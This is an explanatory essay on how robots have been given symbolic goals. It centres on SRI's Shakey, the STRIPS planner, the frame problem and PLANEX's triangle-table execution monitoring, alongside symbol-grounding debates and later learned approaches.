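# How robots have been given symbolic goals: lessons from Shakey, behavior-based robotics and learned agents

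## What it takes to give a robot a symbolic goal

A symbolic goal is a statement that a robot has to make true, such as "box 2 blocks this door". The statement consists of words or logical symbols, while the robot has camera images, touch signals and motors, so engineers have to connect the two. In the late 1960s, a group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) wrote goals as formulas in logic and used a planning program to find actions that would achieve them. In the 1980s, several researchers decided that the formulas did more harm than good, and they built agents that used much less detailed descriptions of their surroundings, or none. Since about 2022, many robots have been given goals as ordinary English sentences, which large neural networks help turn into movement. With all these methods, the machine still has to establish whether the goal actually holds, a difficulty that the SRI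 group met early.

### A door, a room and a box

SRI's robot, Shakey, was a wheeled platform with a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors, and a large computer controlled it by radio. The project ran from 1966 to 1972. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, reprinted parts of its technical reports, among them the plan for an experiment that the group later carried out and filmed. It begins with a person typing an order at a teletype: "Use box 2 to block door DPDPCLK from room RCLK." RCLK was the room with a clock on the wall, and DPDPCLK was the door between that room and the one with the PDP-10 computer. A program named ENGROB translated the English into a formula:

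`BLOCKED(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2)`

BLOCKED is a predicate, a named property or relation that is true or false of given objects. It takes three objects: a door, the room on the blocked side, and the thing blocking it. Applying a predicate to specific objects makes a statement, and a goal is a statement that the robot has to make true. Because the formula names BOX2, a different box in front of the same door would not meet the goal, even though nobody could get through.

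To plan, Shakey's programs needed a description of the starting situation. They took it from a stored model, the robot's internal record of facts about its surroundings. For this experiment, the model held 170 statements, a large number for the time. According to some, box 2 was in the clock room, Shakey could push it, and the door was unblocked on the clock-room side. Others gave the positions of boxes and doorway edges in feet.

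The planner, STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), then looked for a sequence of actions leading from this record to one in which the goal formula is true. It used descriptions of actions called operators, each of which lists the action's preconditions, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. The operator BLOCK requires that the robot and the box be in the same room, that the box be pushable, and that the door be unblocked on that room's side and lead to another room. It deletes the old positions of the robot and the box, along with the fact that the door is unblocked. It adds the facts that the box blocks the door and that the robot is next to the box. Shakey started two doorways away from the clock room, so a sequence of five operators solves the problem: go to the first door, go through it, go to the second, go through that, and BLOCK.

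On paper, the plan is complete once its last operator has added the goal formula to the record. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, a retrospective that includes two members of the project, describe a chasm between a planner that only has to print its plan and one whose plan a physical robot must execute. The robot also needs a goal test, a procedure that decides while the robot runs whether the goal holds. Shakey's supervising program looked in the stored model for the facts that made the goal true. The reliability of this test depends heavily on how those facts got there. A camera may have confirmed them, or a program may have written them in because an action had ended.

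A comparison with SHRDLU shows why this problem is particular to robots. SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's 1968 language program, moved virtual blocks in response to typed English. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains that its programmer fixed the meaning of words like "red" and "block" by tying them to features of virtual objects. Because the blocks existed only inside the computer, SHRDLU's record of them was, for practical purposes, the world itself and could not become outdated. Shakey's boxes stood on a real floor, where anybody could move them without updating Shakey's record.

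### Three links that break separately

Three connections must hold for BLOCKED(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2) to be useful as a goal, and any one can fail while the other two hold.

One requirement is a way to get from sensor data to the truth of a predicate. Shakey's action programs chose their next step by evaluating predicates, generally from the stored model. The SRI reports warn that if the information in the model is wrong, the resulting action will usually be inappropriate, though they add that a wrong action often exposes the error, for instance when the robot bumps into something. Suppose a colleague carries box 2 out of the clock room overnight. The model still places it there, so the robot sets off to push a box that has gone, even though its plan is logically valid and its motors work. A subtler weakness is that BLOCKED had no margin of error, although the model held an estimate of the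 probable error in each box's position. The formula was either in the model or not, however uncertain the position it depended on.

Operators must also be linked to real motion. The SRI group separated operators, which were used only for planning, from action routines, the programs that moved the robot. The operator BLOCK always succeeds by definition, but the routine of the same name has to drive to a box and push it across a room. Nilsson warns that starting an action does not guarantee its completion. A limit switch may cut it short, or the radio link may fail. When Shakey rolled forward and hit an obstacle, the control software counted the movement as "settled", which meant only that it was over. An action can fail even when the sensing is faultless, and the record may then correctly show that the box has stopped three feet short of the door.

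The last link is between the formula and what the person wanted, and it can be loose. In Shakey's model, the edges of door DPDPCLK are at 25.8 and 30.8 feet, so the opening is five feet wide. The model treats each box as a circle drawn around it. The circle for box 2 has a radius of less than two feet, so the box covers less than four feet of the doorway and leaves more than a foot clear. The description of BLOCK requires only that the box end up directly in front of the door. With the box in the middle, the gap on either side is at most a foot and a half, which is too narrow for Shakey's two-foot-wide platform. BLOCKED is therefore a reasonable predicate for planning Shakey's own routes, but it would not serve someone who wanted to keep a dog in the clock room, because the dog could leave through the gap. The formula also doesn't specify how long the door must stay blocked, so blocking it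 for one second satisfies the goal.

These failures need different repairs. Better cameras or more frequent looking help with the first link. For the second, the usual remedy is execution monitoring, which means checking during a plan whether its steps are having the expected effects. But a monitor that reads the stored model will catch a failed push only if the model reflects the failure, so the second repair depends on the first. Neither repair helps with the third link. Even a perfect goal test checks only whether the formula is satisfied, so if the formula is wrong, the robot will stop in the wrong situation.

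### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Shakey's design belongs to an approach that Newell and Simon turned into a general claim about intelligence in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published in 1976. They define a physical symbol system as a machine that contains structures built from symbols (physical patterns such as the stored formula above) and has processes for creating, copying, changing and destroying those structures. They hypothesise that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. By this they mean that anything that shows general intelligence will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and that any such system of sufficient size can be organised to show it.

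They proposed this as an empirical hypothesis. Robot builders in particular could refute the claim that such symbols are "necessary" by building a machine that acts with general intelligence without them.

Newell and Simon also needed to explain how a symbol refers to an object. They gave a practical definition, in which an expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. BOX2 meets this definition because Shakey's programs can use the name to look up the box's position, drive there and push it. The definition doesn't cover how to maintain this access, so that is left to the engineer. After the colleague has carried the box away, the name is still in the record, but the programs can't use it to reach the box until a sensor finds the box again.

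### Two senses of grounding

Grounding is the connection, through sensing and action, between a symbol and what it stands for. Engineers and philosophers both worry about grounding, but mostly about different problems with it.

An engineer asks whether a symbol tracks its object, such as whether the record for BOX2 changes when box 2 moves, or whether BLOCKED becomes false when someone drags the box aside. Experiments can answer this by counting how often the record and the room disagree. Philosophers ask whether the symbol means anything to the system itself or only to the people who read it. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) gave this question its name. The word "symbol" also has different meanings in the two discussions. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015), a survey, recounts a proposal by the roboticist Luc Steels to use "c-symbols" for the symbols of computer science and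 "m-symbols" for the meaning-laden symbols studied in the humanities and cognitive sciences.

A robot can do well on the engineering question and badly on the philosophical one. In classical AI, according to *Machines of Meaning* (2024), the system's designer does all the grounding. This fits Shakey, since people at SRI decided which object the symbol BOX2 referred to and wrote the programs that maintained the link. An engineer has no reason to object if the programs work, but the philosopher's main complaint is that the meaning comes from outside the robot. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) locates the meaning of many words in people's experience with the world. Shakey did poorly by that measure, because its programs represented a box as little more than a position, a shape, a radius and a marker for whether it could be pushed.

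*Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) makes much the same distinction. It reserves grounding "in the strong sense" for meaning that is intrinsic to the system, and separates this from the anchoring problem in robotics, which is to create and maintain the correspondence between a symbol for a physical object and the sensor data from that object. Even if a robot did this flawlessly, its symbols might still have no intrinsic meaning.

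In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, Müller (2015) distinguishes an easy problem from a hard one. The easy problem is to explain the abilities and functions that come with meaning and reproduce them in an artificial agent. The hard problem is to explain how physics gives rise to meaning at all, which he ties to the problem of conscious experience. He considers only the easy problem urgent, and keeping BLOCKED accurate for a doorway is a small part of it. He also argues that meaning requires a difference between right and wrong use, which a system without goals lacks because nothing counts as success for it. Steels's robots develop words by communicating with one another, but Müller finds that their programmers supplied the standard for success. The same is true of Shakey, because SRI decided what would count as a blocked door.

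The philosophical and engineering questions overlap at one point. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five uses of the word "grounding", two of which matter for a robot. Referential grounding connects a representation to a thing in the world. Sensorimotor grounding connects it to sensory and motor representations inside the same system. They argue that sensorimotor grounding cannot substitute for referential grounding, because it ties one representation to another without explaining how either connects to the world. Their concern is intrinsic meaning, but engineers face a similar problem, since the symbol BLOCKED may agree exactly with the robot's latest processed image while both are wrong about the doorway. They also conclude that having a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. If they are right, putting symbols in a mobile robot does not by itself answer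 the philosophical question, however much it helps the engineer.

### Four questions and ten cases

Four questions cover most of the important differences in how robots with goals link symbols to the world. Each is followed by the answer for Shakey.

1. What does the goal consist of? A formula in logic, built from predicates and fixed names for objects.
2. What decides whether it holds? A program that looks for the relevant facts in the stored model.
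3. When does the check happen? Between actions, each time an action routine has finished.
4. How does the check go wrong? The model and the room part company, and the program reads the model.

The answer to the second question largely determines the answer to the fourth. A robot that tests its goal on current sensor readings and keeps no record can't be misled by an outdated one, but it also can't test anything out of view, such as a box in another room. Most designs since Shakey similarly avoid one kind of error by accepting another. Nine of the ten cases below are ways of building an agent, and the other, Harnad's, is a philosophical challenge to them.

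- Shakey (1966–1972): a planner works towards a formula, and a supervising program checks the result against a stored model.
- Pengi (1987): a program that plays a video game refers to things by their present relation to itself, as in "the block I am pushing".
- Situated automata and Gapps (mid to late 1980s): a compiler turns goals into circuits before the robot starts to run.
- Brooks's robots (from the mid-1980s): many simple sensor-to-motor processes run at once, without an explicit goal or a central model.
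- Harnad's symbol grounding problem (1990): how could symbols mean something to the system that uses them?
- Teleo-reactive programs (1994): an ordered list of condition-action rules, with the goal at the top, runs under continuous checking.
- Anchoring (from about 2000): a maintained record links one object's name to the sensor data that come from that object.
- Language models that choose robot skills (from 2022): a language model takes a request in English and selects among actions that the robot can already perform.
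- Robot policies trained end to end on instructions (from 2022): a single neural network takes in images and a sentence and puts out motions.
- Learned predicates (from the 2010s): a program learns from data how to recognise when a predicate is true, and in some cases which predicates to have.

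## Shakey: how a goal in logic was tied to cameras and touch sensors

SRI built two complete sets of software for Shakey, and much of the second was a response to faults in the first. The 1969 version described the floor twice, once as a grid of occupied and empty squares and once as statements in logic. Raphael (1972), in *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute*, recalls that keeping track of when the two descriptions disagreed soon became intractable. The 1969 version also ran each plan from start to finish without checking any step, so a long plan had almost no chance of success. For the 1971 version, the group kept the vehicle, moved to a larger computer and rewrote nearly everything else around a single stored model that every program could read and change.

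### Five levels and one stored model

The new system had five levels. The lowest was the vehicle and its radio links. The second consisted of low-level actions such as ROLL and TILT, each of which commanded one simple movement. The third contained action routines for skills such as pushing a box or going through a door. On the fourth level, STRIPS arranged these routines into a plan, and on the fifth, a program called PLANEX carried out the plan and monitored it.

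Goals and sensor readings met in the stored model. Raphael, Duda and colleagues, in *Research and Applications*, their 1971 report to NASA, list all 170 statements. Apart from one that classes it as an object, these are the ones about box 2:

```
INROOM(BOX2, RCLK)
AT(BOX2, 26, 27)
DAT(BOX2, 0.1)
RADIUS(BOX2, 1.5)
SHAPE(BOX2, BOX)
PUSHABLE(BOX2)
```

AT gives a position in feet, on one set of axes for all the rooms, and DAT gives the probable error in that position. The robot had its own AT and DAT, plus a heading (THETA) and a heading error (DTHETA). SRI kept the robot's positions and errors in separate statements to make planning easier, since STRIPS could then use a position and ignore its error. Lower-level programs increased the robot's estimated error after every movement, and once the estimate passed a tolerance, the robot stopped to take a picture.

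### How STRIPS finds a plan

STRIPS may apply an operator if a theorem prover can derive its precondition from the current model. The operator's delete list and add list then give a new, hypothetical model:

`new model = (old model − delete list) ∪ add list`

The operators contain parameters in place of particular doors, rooms and boxes, so a single description of BLOCK covers every door. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, combined a theorem prover named QA3 with a search strategy from an older program, the General Problem Solver, which looks for differences between the present situation and the goal and picks actions that reduce them. The search repeats four steps:

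1. Try to prove the goal from the current model.
2. If the proof gets stuck, find an operator whose add list contains a statement that would let it continue.
3. Make the precondition of that operator the new subgoal, and return to step 1.
4. When a precondition has a proof, apply the operator and return to the goal it was serving, now in the new model.

The door-blocking plan is easiest to follow backwards from its goal, `BLOCKED(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2)`. The initial model contains `UNBLOCKED(DPDPCLK, RCLK)`, so the attempt to prove the goal fails. BLOCK is the only operator with BLOCKED on its add list, and matching that list against the goal determines the door, the room and the box. Four of BLOCK's five preconditions already hold. The fifth, `INROOM(ROBOT, RCLK)`, is false because Shakey starts in a room called RUNI, so it becomes the next subgoal.

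GOTHRUDR, the operator for going through a door, can put the robot in the clock room. That room has four doors, so several versions of GOTHRUDR would do, and STRIPS treats the choice as a branching search. One branch uses DMYSCLK, the door from the neighbouring room RMYS. For this, the robot must be in RMYS and next to the door. GOTO2, which takes the robot to a door or an object in the same room, supplies the second condition once the first holds. To get into RMYS, the robot needs another GOTHRUDR, this time through the door DUNIMYS, and to get next to that door it needs another GOTO2. The preconditions of this last GOTO2 are all in the initial model, so the chain ends there. STRIPS can now apply the operators in forward order:

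| Operator | Main facts deleted | Facts added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GOTO2(DUNIMYS) | AT(ROBOT, 7, 5) | NEXTTO(ROBOT, DUNIMYS) |
| GOTHRUDR(DUNIMYS, RUNI, RMYS) | INROOM(ROBOT, RUNI) | INROOM(ROBOT, RMYS), NEXTTO(ROBOT, DUNIMYS) |
| GOTO2(DMYSCLK) | NEXTTO(ROBOT, DUNIMYS) | NEXTTO(ROBOT, DMYSCLK) |
| GOTHRUDR(DMYSCLK, RMYS, RCLK) | INROOM(ROBOT, RMYS) | INROOM(ROBOT, RCLK), NEXTTO(ROBOT, DMYSCLK) |
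| BLOCK(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2) | AT(BOX2, 26, 27), UNBLOCKED(DPDPCLK, RCLK) | BLOCKED(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2), NEXTTO(ROBOT, BOX2) |

The final model contains the goal, so the proof succeeds at once. The model has no position for the robot or box 2, because the operators delete the old coordinates and add no new ones. STRIPS therefore proves that the box blocks the door without having the box's coordinates, and leaves all the geometry to the action routine.

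STRIPS also saved the plan in a general form, with parameters in place of the particular rooms, doors and box. For a second task, unblocking DMYSCLK, it could reuse the saved plan's first four operators with different rooms and add one UNBLOCK at the end.

### The frame problem

The table omits nearly everything in the model. It has no entry for box 1 staying where it was when the robot goes to a door, or for the other doors staying unblocked. Getting a program to assume such things was difficult, and this difficulty became known as the frame problem, which is how to represent what an action leaves unchanged without listing each case.

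The problem arose from the way the first Shakey used logic. An axiom is supposed to be true for all time, but "the robot is at A" stops being true when the robot moves away. The first version handled this with Cordell Green's method, which adds the state of the world to each statement. `At(A, S0)` means that the robot is at A in state S0, which remains true whatever happens later. An action is a function from one state to another, so `go(A, B, S0)` is the state that results when the robot goes from A to B, starting in S0. To make a plan, the system uses a theorem prover to show that a state with the desired property exists, then reads the plan off from the proof.

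Raphael gives an example with a robot at A and an open window at B. The robot has to close the window. One axiom describes how going somewhere changes the robot's position, and another says that an open window is closed after the robot, standing at it, shuts it. These are not enough. The window was open in S0, but the robot shuts it in a later state, after the journey, and nothing yet implies that it is still open then. The programmer has to add an axiom which says that an open window remains open when the robot moves:

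`Open(x, s) ⊃ Open(x, go(y, z, s))`

A robot with more abilities may need an axiom like this for each combination of an action and a kind of fact that the action doesn't change. Shakey's eight operators and ten kinds of fact could require up to eighty. The theorem prover must also use these axioms. If a plan moves a box in its fifth step, the prover may have to show for each of the first four steps that the box stays where it was.

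Nilsson and Fikes reversed the default. An operator lists only the relations it affects, and STRIPS assumes that everything else remains true. Box 2 is still at (26, 27) after the first four rows of the table only because no operator has deleted that statement. This saved a great deal of search, but it avoids the problem more than it solves it. A separate procedure updates the model outside the logic, so the result is not proved. If a delete list omits a statement that the action makes false, the model is wrong. The convention also does not account for changes that the robot did not cause.

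Facts derived from other facts are easy to overlook when a robot's model is updated. Suppose a program works out from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other, and stores this as a NEXTTO statement. If the robot then pushes one box away, both its old position and the NEXTTO statement must be deleted, but the programmer who wrote the push routine may not know that NEXTTO exists. The SRI group therefore chose a set of primitive predicates, such as AT and INROOM, and made the action routines responsible only for those. Every other statement carried a list of the primitive statements it depended on. Whenever a program fetched such a statement, the system first checked that everything on the list was still in the model, and deleted the statement if anything was missing. An obsolete NEXTTO statement could therefore stay in the model only until a program tried to fetch it.

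SRI did not keep to this rule. The April 1971 list of primitive predicates, which Nilsson reprinted, omits NEXTTO and BLOCKED, but the finished action routines changed both directly. The operators had to do the same, but PUSH, which moves a box to given coordinates, does not delete BLOCKED as UNBLOCK does. If Shakey used PUSH to move box 2 away from the door, the formula for box 2 blocking the door would remain unless the system had recorded that the formula depended on the box's position.

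### From BLOCK to the push bar

The single BLOCK step in the plan runs an action routine of the same name, which calls PUSH to plan a path for box 2 across the room to the doorway. The model represents each box as a circle with a radius of 1.5 feet, so their centres must stay at least three feet apart. A straight line from box 2 to the middle of the doorway passes only about two feet from the centre of box 1, at (25, 22), so the push has two legs. For each leg, Shakey drives to the far side of box 2, rolls forward until a touch sensor meets it, and calls PUSH1, the lowest-level pushing routine.

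Shakey had seven wire "cat-whiskers" around its edge and a push bar that distinguished light contact from hard contact. After each roll or turn, the system packed these readings into a single number and wrote it into the model as `WHISKERS(ROBOT, ...)`, one of the predicates most closely tied to a sensor. Touch could also stop the robot without any planning. Unless a routine overrode these reflexes, Shakey halted when a whisker touched something or when the push bar lost contact with the object it was pushing. If the bar registered hard contact, the robot backed away six inches.

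Every action routine is a table. Each row has a test, some actions, and the name of the row to try next. The interpreter tests the rows from the top and carries out the actions in the first row whose test is true. The goal is usually in the top row, with situations further from it below, and after each action the scan usually starts again from the goal. PUSH1 works through these tests in order:

1. The box is close enough to its target: finish.
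2. The box's position is too uncertain: stop.
3. The box has gone past its target: stop.
4. The push bar is on hard, so the box has met something immovable: record where the box is and stop.
5. The front whisker is touching the box: roll forward by the remaining distance, record the new position of the box, and go back to the first test.

This arrangement handled ordinary failures well. If a push fell short, the first test stayed false, and if the box was still in contact, the fifth row triggered another push. If a push succeeded early, it ended early. The teleo-reactive programs of 1994 use the same goal-first ordering but evaluate their conditions continuously. Shakey's tables evaluated them only between actions, which left a risk of endless repetition when an action kept failing. To limit this, the interpreter counted how often it had used each row. By default it would carry out a row's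 actions three times, and if the row's test was true a fourth time, the routine stopped and returned to its caller. The designers conceded that this count was an indirect and possibly very poor measure of progress.

With a few exceptions, Shakey's routines return no answer or error message. Each routine updates the stored model, and the program that called it must check the model to see what happened. SRI chose this design because errors mostly occur in simple low-level routines that can't repair them, and if every possible message were passed up, the higher-level programs would have too many kinds to interpret.

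The model's information about a pushed box comes partly from calculation. PUSH1 computes the box's new position from the robot's position, adding 1.5 feet for the front of the vehicle and another half foot after hard contact, which matches the six inches the robot has backed off. The BLOCK routine then replaces `UNBLOCKED(DPDPCLK, RCLK)` with `BLOCKED(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2)`. The goal formula thus enters the model because a push has ended, and the description of BLOCK doesn't mention taking a picture of the doorway.

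PUSH also has a tolerance of two feet unless the caller specifies another. If BLOCK uses the default, box 2 may end up two feet to one side of the middle of the door. That would leave a gap of about three feet on the other side, so the model could list the door as blocked even though Shakey would fit through it.

### Looking only when a number is too large

The camera took about ten seconds to switch on and drew a lot of battery power, so SRI's programs used it sparingly. An action routine called one of six small vision programs, each of which answered a single question, rather than describing the scene in general, and entered the answer in the model.

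PICLOC determines where the robot is. A routine that drives in a straight line calls it when the robot's error estimate exceeds the tolerance for the journey. PICLOC selects a landmark from the model, such as a door jamb or the corner of a room, and points the camera where it should appear. It then finds the line of the baseboard in the picture and locates the landmark on it, since a stretch of baseboard ends at a door jamb and two stretches meet at a corner. PICLOC uses the difference between the landmark's expected and actual positions in the picture to correct AT and THETA, and lowers the two error estimates.

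Its accuracy was between 5 and 10 per cent of the distance, and could hardly have been better given the geometry. The distance to a point on the floor is *d* = *h* / tan θ, where *h* is the height of the camera (about 4.1 feet) and θ is the angle at which it looks down. The model gives the error in that angle as 0.7 degrees. For a point twenty feet away, this error alone shifts the calculated distance by about 1.3 feet.

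OBLOC finds a box whose position the model already gives roughly. During a push, the routine in charge calls it if the uncertainty about the box has grown too large. OBLOC relies on a program called LOBLOC, which needs to see at least two of the lower corners of the box and to have the robot's own position to within about a foot. LOBLOC works in this order:

1. It aims the camera at the spot where the box should be and takes a coarse picture.
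2. It computes from the model where the floor meets the wall, and erases everything above that line.
3. It divides the rest into regions of even brightness and merges the fragments.
4. It scores each region on its area, outline, brightness and height in the picture, and takes the best match as the floor.
5. It picks the neighbouring regions that are most likely to be faces of the box.
6. It finds the corners where those faces meet the floor, and converts them to coordinates on the assumption that the box stands on the floor.

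Shakey's vision programs use the stored model to determine where to point the camera, which part of the picture to keep and what the floor should border on. This made the task feasible in 1971, but it also means that a serious mistake in the model can spoil the observation that ought to correct it. The test for calling these programs has a similar limit because it relies on Shakey's error estimate. The estimate grows when Shakey moves, so it is a reasonable guide to the error caused by slipping wheels. It does not grow when a person carries a box away, so the error recorded in `DAT(BOX2, 0.1)` would stay at a tenth of a foot wherever the box was.

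An action routine calls CLEARPATH before the robot moves through a room whose contents are unknown, however good the position estimate is. CLEARPATH examines only the strip of floor along the intended path for changes in brightness, while the range-finder checks for large objects close by. The result is "clear", "unknown" or "blocked", the last with a rough location. In the plan for the door-blocking experiment, Raphael and colleagues place an unexpected box in front of DMYSCLK. CLEARPATH reports an obstacle, and another vision program measures it, names it BOX3, and enters a BLOCKED formula recording that BOX3 blocks the door. This formula comes from a camera image, but a completed push produces one of the same form at the end of the task, and nothing in the two formulas indicates which is better supported.

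### Rooms arranged for the camera

Such simple programs could work only because SRI had arranged the robot's surroundings to suit them. Each arrangement let a program answer a hard question about an image with an easy calculation. The fullest account of these arrangements dates from 1968 and describes the first system, but the vision programs of 1971 still relied on several of them.

Shakey could compute its AT and THETA because dark moulding ran along the foot of the light walls. PICLOC only had to find a dark line, and the model already gave the position of every wall. Each wall ran parallel to an axis, so one number was enough to give its position.

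SRI used rectangular blocks and wedges as the boxes, and painted each surface a single colour without markings because a printed label could have split a face into several regions in the picture. Each plain face appeared as one patch of even brightness, and its lower corners gave AT for the object. Black paint gave the best contrast for the camera, but the range-finder needed reflected light, so the group changed to red, which looked dark to the camera and still reflected enough light.

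CLEARPATH could treat a change in brightness as an obstacle because the lighting was controlled and the floor was plain. Regularly spaced fluorescent lamps and pale surfaces nearly eliminated shadows, and SRI chose floor tiles without detectable markings. In the first runs, however, the camera unexpectedly picked up the texture of the tiles when it pointed steeply downwards, and the program raised false alarms. Requiring a longer unbroken edge fixed this, but shadows and reflections could still cause other faults. Nilsson reprints the group's conclusion that only a more thorough analysis of the scene would solve some of these cases.

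The last preparation was to restrict where new objects could appear. In the model, the predicate ROOMSTATUS marked every room as known except RMYS, the "mystery room", and the programs assumed that new objects turned up only there. This let them name boxes without recognising them. When LOBLOC found an object in a known room, it assigned the measurements to the nearest recorded object, while in an unknown room it created a new name. In effect, BOX2 meant the object closest to where BOX2 was last recorded, so if two boxes in the clock room changed places, each would be given the other's name.

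The rule also determined how Shakey responded to a collision. If it hit something unexpected in the mystery room, the vision program for bumps looked for a new object. In a known room, the same program called PICLOC to correct the robot's position, because everything else was assumed to be where the model placed it. If Shakey had bumped into a suitcase left on the floor of the clock room, it would have checked its own position. Raphael describes the experiments of this period as taking place in a static environment, with the robot as the only active element.

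## Shakey's plan executor, and where the link from goal to sensing broke

When STRIPS had found a plan, PLANEX, the program at the top of Shakey's five levels, carried it out. After each action, PLANEX kept the same plan and worked out how much of it the robot still had to do. Making a new plan after every step would have been the simplest protection against failed actions, but Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) rejected this as too slow in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*. In their timings, STRIPS took three to fourteen minutes to make plans of four to seven steps when it could not reuse an earlier one.

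### Kernels and the triangle table

The method, which Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, describes, depends on sets of facts called kernels. The kernel of a step contains the facts that must be true just before it if that step and all the later ones are to succeed. PLANEX computes the kernels backward from the goal, using the facts that STRIPS relied on in its proofs:

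```
kernel of the goal = facts used to prove the goal
kernel of step i   = facts used to prove the precondition of step i
                     ∪ (kernel of step i+1 − facts added by step i)
```

The subtraction is there because a fact that a step will bring about need not be true beforehand.

In the door-blocking plan, the kernel of the goal is the single formula `BLOCKED(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2)`. BLOCK adds that formula, so the kernel of BLOCK contains only its own five preconditions. The step before it takes Shakey through the door DMYSCLK into the clock room. That step adds `INROOM(ROBOT, RCLK)`, one of BLOCK's preconditions, so its kernel leaves that formula out. The kernel contains nine facts, BLOCK's other four preconditions and the five preconditions for going through the door.

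PLANEX checks only the conditions in the kernels. No kernel includes the coordinates of box 2, so the box can be anywhere in the clock room. However, `INROOM(BOX2, RCLK)` is in every kernel up to the one for BLOCK. If a vision program recorded that the box had left the room, PLANEX would detect at its next check that the plan could no longer work, even if Shakey was still two doorways away.

Many facts belong to several kernels, and proving them took a lot of computing time. An SRI colleague, John Munson, suggested storing them in a table, so that PLANEX need test each fact only once. A row contains the facts that one step needs, and a column contains the facts that one step supplies. For the last two steps of the door-blocking plan, it looks like this:

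| Needed for | True beforehand | Supplied by GOTHRUDR | Supplied by BLOCK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GOTHRUDR(DMYSCLK, RMYS, RCLK) | INROOM(ROBOT, RMYS), NEXTTO(ROBOT, DMYSCLK), JOINSROOMS(DMYSCLK, RMYS, RCLK), UNBLOCKED(DMYSCLK, RMYS), UNBLOCKED(DMYSCLK, RCLK) | | |
| BLOCK(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2) | INROOM(BOX2, RCLK), PUSHABLE(BOX2), UNBLOCKED(DPDPCLK, RCLK), JOINSROOMS(DPDPCLK, RCLK, RPDP) | INROOM(ROBOT, RCLK) | |
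| The goal | | | BLOCKED(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2) |

The filled cells form a triangle, since no step can use facts that a later step supplies. The kernel of a step consists of the facts in its row and all the rows below, but only in the columns to the left of the step's own column. For BLOCK, these are exactly its five preconditions. The kernel of the goal is the whole bottom row.

PLANEX scans the table roughly from left to right and from the bottom up, so it begins with the goal. When the theorem prover fails to prove a fact, PLANEX rules out every kernel that contains it and moves on to the latest kernel that may still be true. If the prover can prove every fact in the goal's kernel, PLANEX reports success. Otherwise it runs the step with the latest true kernel and scans again when that step ends.

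The latest true kernel (the "highest", in SRI's numbering) belongs to the permissible step nearest the goal. Under this rule, PLANEX skips a step whose effects already hold and repeats one whose effects have failed to appear. It also leaves out detours that STRIPS sometimes put in a plan, such as an action followed by its reverse. If no kernel is true, STRIPS receives each kernel as a separate goal, because one or two new steps may be enough to return the robot to the old plan. Some of this replanning may be unnecessary, because a kernel records the facts used in the proofs that STRIPS found, and other facts might have supported the same steps.

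According to Fikes, a kernel guarantees that the remaining steps will complete the task if the kernel is true in the robot's actual surroundings and every action has the effects in its description. PLANEX checks whether the kernel follows from the stored model, but it can't check either of these conditions directly.

### Three boxes and a faulty model

Fikes shows how the method deals with errors using a task in which the robot must push three boxes together. He calls it an "anticipated scenario", so it describes what the programs should do rather than a recorded run. The goal is `NEXTTO(B1, B2) ∧ NEXTTO(B2, B3)`. B1 and B2 are in room R1 with the robot, and B3 is in room R2.

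The model contains three mistakes. It has B1 in the wrong place, when B1 is already next to B2. It omits a box, B5, that stands in the robot's way. It lists the door between the two rooms, D1, as open when it is closed. From this model, STRIPS makes a six-step plan: go to B1, push it to B2, go into R2, go to B3, push B3 into R1, and push B3 to B2.

At the first scan, the prover can't derive `NEXTTO(B1, B2)`, which rules out every kernel from the third step on. The robot isn't next to B1 either, so it can't start pushing. PLANEX therefore runs the first step, and on the way to B1 the robot bumps into B5. The action routine backs the robot off, takes a picture, adds B5 to the model and returns. None of the facts in the table has changed, so PLANEX runs the same step again, this time with a route around B5. When the robot reaches B1's recorded position and touches nothing, the routine takes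 another picture and corrects the position.

The prover can now derive `NEXTTO(B1, B2)`, so PLANEX skips the push and sends the robot towards R2. At D1, the robot finds the door closed, and the routine corrects the model. No kernel is true any longer, so STRIPS plans a detour through a third room to fetch B3 and push it into R1. After the detour, only `NEXTTO(B2, B3)` is missing, so PLANEX resumes the original plan at its last step.

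The example works because the robot runs into each mistake. The result would have been worse if the model had placed B1 next to B2 when it was across the room. `NEXTTO(B1, B2)` would then be provable from the start, so PLANEX would skip both steps that involve B1, and no later step would send the robot there. Unless the robot came across B1 by accident, it would fetch B3, push it to B2 and report success with B1 still across the room. Skipping finished work saves time when the model is right, but when the model wrongly shows work as finished, the same rule removes the actions that would have exposed the error.

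### A box in front of the door

The door-blocking experiment was meant to show another kind of recovery, which depends on storing plans in general form. Fikes and colleagues could not simply replace each name in a plan with its own parameter, because some of the names have to match. Their program repeats the proofs with parameters to find which ones must. For example, in a plan to fetch a box from the next room, the robot must enter the room that contains the box, but it may then push the box into a room other than the one it started from.

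PLANEX receives this general plan with only the names in the goal filled in. For the door-blocking task, these are DPDPCLK, the clock room and box 2. PLANEX chooses the other rooms and doors while the plan is running, and may change them. In the planned experiment, Shakey has just entered the mystery room when its camera detects BOX3, the unexpected box in front of DMYSCLK. DMYSCLK is the only door between the mystery room and the clock room, so the route in the original plan no longer works.

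PLANEX then finds that the general plan fits the new situation from its first step, with the mystery room as the starting point and the PDP-10 room in the middle. Without further planning by STRIPS, Shakey goes through the PDP-10 room and enters the clock room by DPDPCLK, the door it has to block. It then pushes box 2 in front of that door from the inside.

The 1971 text gives only the expected results of this experiment, but Fikes and colleagues, describing the run that the group later filmed, report that the robot took the detour around the blocked door. This is good evidence that the recovery could work on the real machine. Their paper gives planning times to the second but no count of successful and failed executions, so it doesn't show how often the recovery worked.

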